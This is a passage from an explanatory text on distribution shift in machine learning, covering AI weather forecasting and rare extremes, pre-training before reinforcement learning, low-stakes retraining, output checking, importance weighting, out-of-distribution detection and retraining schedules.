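$\Delta$ stays small if the process behind the right answers is stable and the training data cover its range. $c$ is small if single errors do little harm or a check catches them, and $n$ is small if the owner can soon retrain the model. Because the three factors multiply, a very small one can offset a large one. When the spam filter got its new customer, its error rate rose from 3% to 21%. If she receives 30 messages a day and the owner retrains the filter after a week, it makes about 38 extra mistakes, which might take her a few minutes to fix. The same rise in a program that sets insulin doses could kill someone on the first day.

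### Weather: a stable process with a long record

Supervised learning remains useful for weather forecasting because the atmosphere obeys the same physical laws as it did forty years ago, and weather services have measured it in detail all that time. Forecasters can check each prediction against the actual weather within hours or days. The forecast also doesn't change the weather, whereas a bank's prediction of defaults can change how many customers default.

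Machine-learning weather models are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It gives temperature, wind, pressure and other quantities on a grid of about a million points around the globe. A typical training example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one moment with its state six hours later, so nobody has to label the data. To forecast ten days ahead, the model predicts the next six hours, uses its prediction as the next input, and repeats this until it has taken 40 steps. A physics-based model also moves forward in small steps, but it computes them by solving equations of motion.

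The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a model of this kind, called AIFS, into daily use in February 2025, alongside its physics-based system, IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found AIFS more accurate than IFS for most quantities and forecast lengths.

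Early models of this type tended to blur their forecasts. Suppose the wind in a town will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal probability, depending on the path of a storm. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 20, which is certain to be wrong. Newer models produce an *ensemble*, a set of different forecasts, and some of them train on the continuous ranked probability score,

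$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

where $y$ is what happened and $X$ and $X'$ are two forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble. Lower scores are better. A model that always forecasts 20 gets a score of 10, while an ensemble split evenly between 10 and 30 gets $10 - 5 = 5$, so training favours the ensemble that shows both possibilities.

ECMWF trained its ensemble version on ERA5 data for 1979–2017 and on its own records for 2016–2023. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble for conditions above the surface, and better forecasts of temperature near the ground, though the physics-based ensemble was still better at forecasting wind there. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) instead found the raw physics-based ensemble (IFS) substantially better overall at every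 forecast length it examined. Statistically correcting both systems' forecasts removed much of the difference. Which system is better therefore depends on what forecasters measure and how they process the output, but a model with no built-in physics is now competitive with the best physics-based one on ordinary days.

### Records and storms missing from the data

A model can have a low average error and still forecast rare weather poorly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations. If a model's error were equal at every point and then doubled only at those points, its average error would rise by only 0.5%.

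Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, searched the weather of 2020 for values beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for the same place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Over the whole year, two of the three main AI models beat ECMWF's physics-based model on temperature for most forecast lengths, and all three beat it on wind. But on the record-breaking cases, the physics-based model did better at almost every forecast length.

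The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each forecast had a soft upper limit. The choice of cases might have caused part of this, because testing only on extremes that happened favours a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which the forecast exceeded the old record, and the physics-based model still performed better.

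These records occurred naturally, so they differ from ordinary weather in many ways at once. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment instead. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. To simulate one, they removed strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and then tested it on even stronger ones.

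Strong cyclones have low pressure at their centres, so Sun and colleagues deleted every training sample in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed almost all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a control set, they removed the same number of samples, none of which contained strong cyclones. For two more sets, they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region each. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, 25 in all, and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, with pressures below 970 hPa.

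| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979–2015 | Storms strengthen much as they did in reality, though somewhat too little |
| A quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Storms barely get below 980 hPa, and weaken if the forecast starts when they are already strong |
| Strong cyclones removed from the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic only | Storms in that region strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa, but generally less than with the full data |

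The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted the storms' paths about as well as the others did, and they predicted ordinary weather and weak cyclones equally well. A standard test would not have revealed the problem. Their training data included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but these examples did not help because those storms draw their energy from a different process and have different winds. Whether training data covers a case therefore depends on the whole situation, and checking the range of each quantity separately can be misleading.

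Tropical cyclones work in much the same way everywhere, and FourCastNet could apply some of what it had learned in one region to another, which is encouraging. For three of the 13 storms tested in the Western Pacific, the network trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as the one trained on all the data. This result is more impressive than the one for the North Atlantic, because the Western Pacific supplied about half of the samples removed from the training data and the North Atlantic only about 9%.

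Sun and colleagues tested only one model, but they expect newer ones to share its weakness because they learn in a similar way. Chalumeau and colleagues examined three newer ensemble models, with mixed results. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did, but it still underestimated the strongest winds. FGN's training data included strong cyclones, so this comparison tests its skill at rare events but doesn't show how it would handle events missing from the data. A storm's path also depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

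Supervised learning is also useful in practical forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its daily work in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues found in *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September it was again the most accurate for storm paths in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

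Google DeepMind's hurricane system also beat the official intensity forecasts for most periods in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), although Cangialosi and colleagues report that human forecasters predicted rapid strengthening better than the models. Gridded data such as ERA5 understate the strongest winds in cyclones, but Google DeepMind also trained the system on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which probably explains why it did well despite FGN's weak winds. If so, better training targets corrected an error that more ERA5 data would have preserved.

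### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Supervised learning can also help where its guarantee fails, if later training corrects the mistakes. To build AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The network learned to predict the human's move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only on human games.

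Pre-training gives language models a similar start. RL needs this start because it can reward only what the model already does occasionally. Suppose a solution consists of 20 correct steps, and each step is one of 50,000 possible tokens. A model that chose at random would find the solution about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. If pre-training gives the model a 70% chance of getting each step right, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and at 90% it succeeds about once in eight.

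A low success rate also slows learning once successes appear. Take the simplest case, in which one adjustable number $z$ sets the probability of success, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward equals $p$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p),$$

which is close to zero when $p$ is. With small steps of plain gradient ascent, getting from a success rate of 1 in 1,250 to one half takes about 115 times as many updates as getting there from 1 in 8. Fortunately, the starting model doesn't have to be good. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved only about 16% of contest problems before RL, and that was enough.

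Human examples are not always necessary. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone, starting with random moves, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. In self-play, even a weak model faces an equally weak opponent, so one side wins every game and the reward always carries information. A model that attempts a hard proof has no such opponent, and all its attempts may fail. Supervised pre-training is therefore most valuable where success is rare and nobody can arrange an easier version of the task.

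### Cheap mistakes and checked answers

Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, described the conditions most favourable to retraining in a 2021 essay, *Low-stakes alignment*. A setting is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When conditions change, the model does badly for a while, but nobody has to foresee the shift because its owners can label some of the new cases and train it on them.

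A classic method called the halving algorithm gives this idea an exact form. It starts with $N$ candidate rules and answers each case by majority vote. After each case, it learns the right answer and discards every rule that was wrong. Each of its own mistakes eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so if one of the candidates is always right, the total number of mistakes is at most

$$\log_2 N.$$

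With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the method runs. This bound needs no i.i.d. assumption because the learner keeps receiving correct answers. The cases can come in any order and from any source, even from an opponent who picks the hardest ones. If the only candidates left are "at least" and "greater than", the first pair of equal numbers shows which is right, and the learner makes at most one mistake in finding out. However, the bound assumes that the right rule never changes, and no computer could keep a list of all the candidates for a large neural network.

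The bound limits how many mistakes occur, but not when they occur or how much harm they do. Nineteen misfiled messages are a nuisance, while one wrong decision at a chemical plant could be a disaster. The low-stakes approach also depends on feedback that some uses never provide. A bank, for instance, doesn't find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. And if the people who label the new cases make systematic errors, retraining teaches the model those errors too.

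Checking a model's answers before anyone relies on them can keep its mistakes from doing serious harm. Suppose a model faces unfamiliar mathematical problems and only 1% of its proofs are right. A program that checks every step can reject the others. If the attempts are independent, 298 of them give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof. The distribution shift then increases the computing time needed, but doesn't lead people to accept false theorems, although someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

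Most checks are less reliable. A set of tests for a computer program covers only some inputs, so a wrong program may pass. If a fraction $p$ of the model's programs are right and pass, and the tests also accept a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of accepted programs that are right is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a check accepts every correct program and 1% of incorrect ones. If half of the programs a model writes are correct, 99% of the accepted ones are correct. If a distribution shift lowers the share of correct programs to 1%, only about half of the accepted ones are correct, and if it lowers the share to 0.01%, only about one in a hundred is. An imperfect check therefore gives the least protection on unfamiliar problems, where the model is wrong most often.

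### Reweighting the data

When the training data contain every kind of case but in the wrong proportions, *importance weighting* can correct the proportions. It assumes covariate shift, so each input has the same right answer in both places. Write $L(x)$ for the expected loss on input $x$. The error in deployment is then

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[w(x)\,L(x)\right],$$

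with the weight $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$. Multiplying the loss on each training case by its weight makes the training average estimate the error in deployment.

Suppose a car's camera system is trained on 10,000 images, 1% of which show night scenes, but the car will drive at night half the time. Each of the 100 night images gets a weight of $0.5/0.01 = 50$, and each of the 9,900 day images gets a weight of $0.5/0.99$, or about 0.505. The two groups then count equally, but the night half of the estimate comes from only 100 images.

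To measure the loss of precision, suppose the losses vary equally by day and by night, with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weighted average is $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. A plain average of $m$ cases has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, so the weighted data are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{100\times 50^2 + 9{,}900\times 0.505^2} \approx 396$$

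ordinary examples. Weighting has removed the bias at the price of 96% of the sample's value. Another 900 night images would raise the figure to about 3,600. To get the same improvement from the original source, the developers would need roughly 82,000 more images, nearly all of them taken by day.

If the developers don't know the weights, they can estimate them without labels by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. The classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, and if it gives an image a probability $s$ of being new, that image's weight is $s/(1-s)$. A night image has a 98% probability of being new, which gives the right weight of about 50.

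If the training data contain no night scenes, $P(x)$ is zero for those scenes and their weights are undefined. Sun and colleagues make the same point about unseen storms, which weighting the loss cannot add to the data. Weighting may also have little effect on a large network that fits its training data perfectly, because a loss of zero stays zero whatever its weight.

Cases missing from the training data have to come from another source, such as simulation. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists simulated extreme events and hybrids of AI and physics among the proposed remedies for the errors that Zhang and colleagues found. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show a way to make such events. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. Using gradient descent, they found small changes to its starting conditions that would send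 it towards the American east coast, as Hurricane Sandy went in 2012. The pressure in the simulated storm fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. If the model that simulates such storms gets extremes wrong, a network trained on them will learn its errors.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A model could also detect that an input is unfamiliar and leave the decision to someone else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) connects this to the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions for which developers claim that a system is safe. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside this domain, while a rare European sign is within it, though the car's network may have seen too few images to learn it. A monitor has to detect both signs as unfamiliar, and the developers must plan what happens after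 an alarm.

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a second model on the same training images to estimate how probable an image is, then reject improbable ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this can fail. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, gave photographs of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10's own test images. The house numbers are smoother and simpler, and a model can assign such images a high probability even if it was not trained on any.

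Another way is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023, using five networks trained without strong cyclones and 51 slightly different starting conditions. All the forecasts had the storm weakening at first and staying above 980 hPa for five days, but the real storm reached Category 5. The networks agreed because their training data lacked the same examples. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that different companies' weather models tend to make errors on the same records, so comparing them would often give false reassurance.

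Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, fewer than 2% of its alarms are real, and the people who handle the alarms may start to ignore them.

The value of abstaining also depends on what the system can do instead. A spam filter can leave a doubtful message in the inbox, and a weather service can consult its physics-based model. A car at motorway speed still has to drive itself to a safe stop in unfamiliar conditions. Hodge and colleagues point out that the operational design domain of a car meant to drive anywhere is the whole real world. The same is true of a general agent, which can ask for help with a particular case but can't be made safe by excluding most of the world from its domain beforehand.

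### Local tests and scheduled retraining

Before a model is used in a new place, its owner can test it on local cases to measure the effect of the shift. By the same calculation as for the spam filter, 1,000 labelled cases give the error rate to within about 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This is enough to discover that a hospital needs a different alarm threshold, as with the Epic sepsis model, but not to rule out rare disasters. If a model has no failures in $n$ test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing that a fatal error happens less than once in 100,000 cases therefore takes about 300,000 cases without a failure.

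ECMWF's AIFS starts its forecasts from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather, so upgrading that system changes AIFS's inputs. In a presentation, ECMWF (2026) described a fault it called "Rain Pox", in which AIFS forecast patches of rain far from any real weather system. One cause was an upgrade that changed the soil moisture values.

Before a larger upgrade in 2026, ECMWF had five months of data from a prototype of the new system. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of retraining the model with these data. When the final stage of training used only the new data, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new behaviour. Mixing the new data with older records worked better, and the retrained model was clearly better than the old one on inputs from the upgraded system.

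The new model had not fully adapted, however. Its errors in near-ground Arctic temperature were up to 30% larger than the old model's with the old inputs, because the upgrade had changed how the physics-based system represents snow on sea ice. Part of the increase may come from the scoring, which compared each version's forecasts with its own system's estimate of the weather. The increase was smaller when measured against real observations. Chantry and colleagues expect more data to help, particularly from the seasons the five months missed.

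How often to retrain is partly a question of cost. Suppose each retraining costs $R$ and drift makes the daily cost of errors rise by $g$ every day until the next one. With $T$ days between retrainings, the average cost per day is

$$\frac{R}{T} + \frac{gT}{2},$$

which is lowest at $T = \sqrt{2R/g}$. A mail company that handles a million messages a day might see its error rate rise by 0.01 points a day, or 100 extra mistakes. If a mistake costs a penny, $g$ is £1, and with a retraining cost of £2,000 the best interval is about 63 days. If each mistake cost £1, it would be about six days. A fixed schedule suits steady drift, whereas a sudden change calls for a monitor that triggers retraining early.

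| Condition | Case | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The process is stable and the data cover its range | Forecasts of ordinary weather | Records and storms beyond anything in the data |
| Later training corrects early mistakes | Pre-training before RL | Useful approaches that the starting model never tries |
| Single errors are cheap and soon come to light | Spam filtering | A rare mistake with a high cost, or missing feedback |
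| A program can check the output | Formal proofs | A formal statement that doesn't match what people meant |
| The owner can test and retrain the model | AIFS after an upgrade | Errors that occur before enough new data exist |
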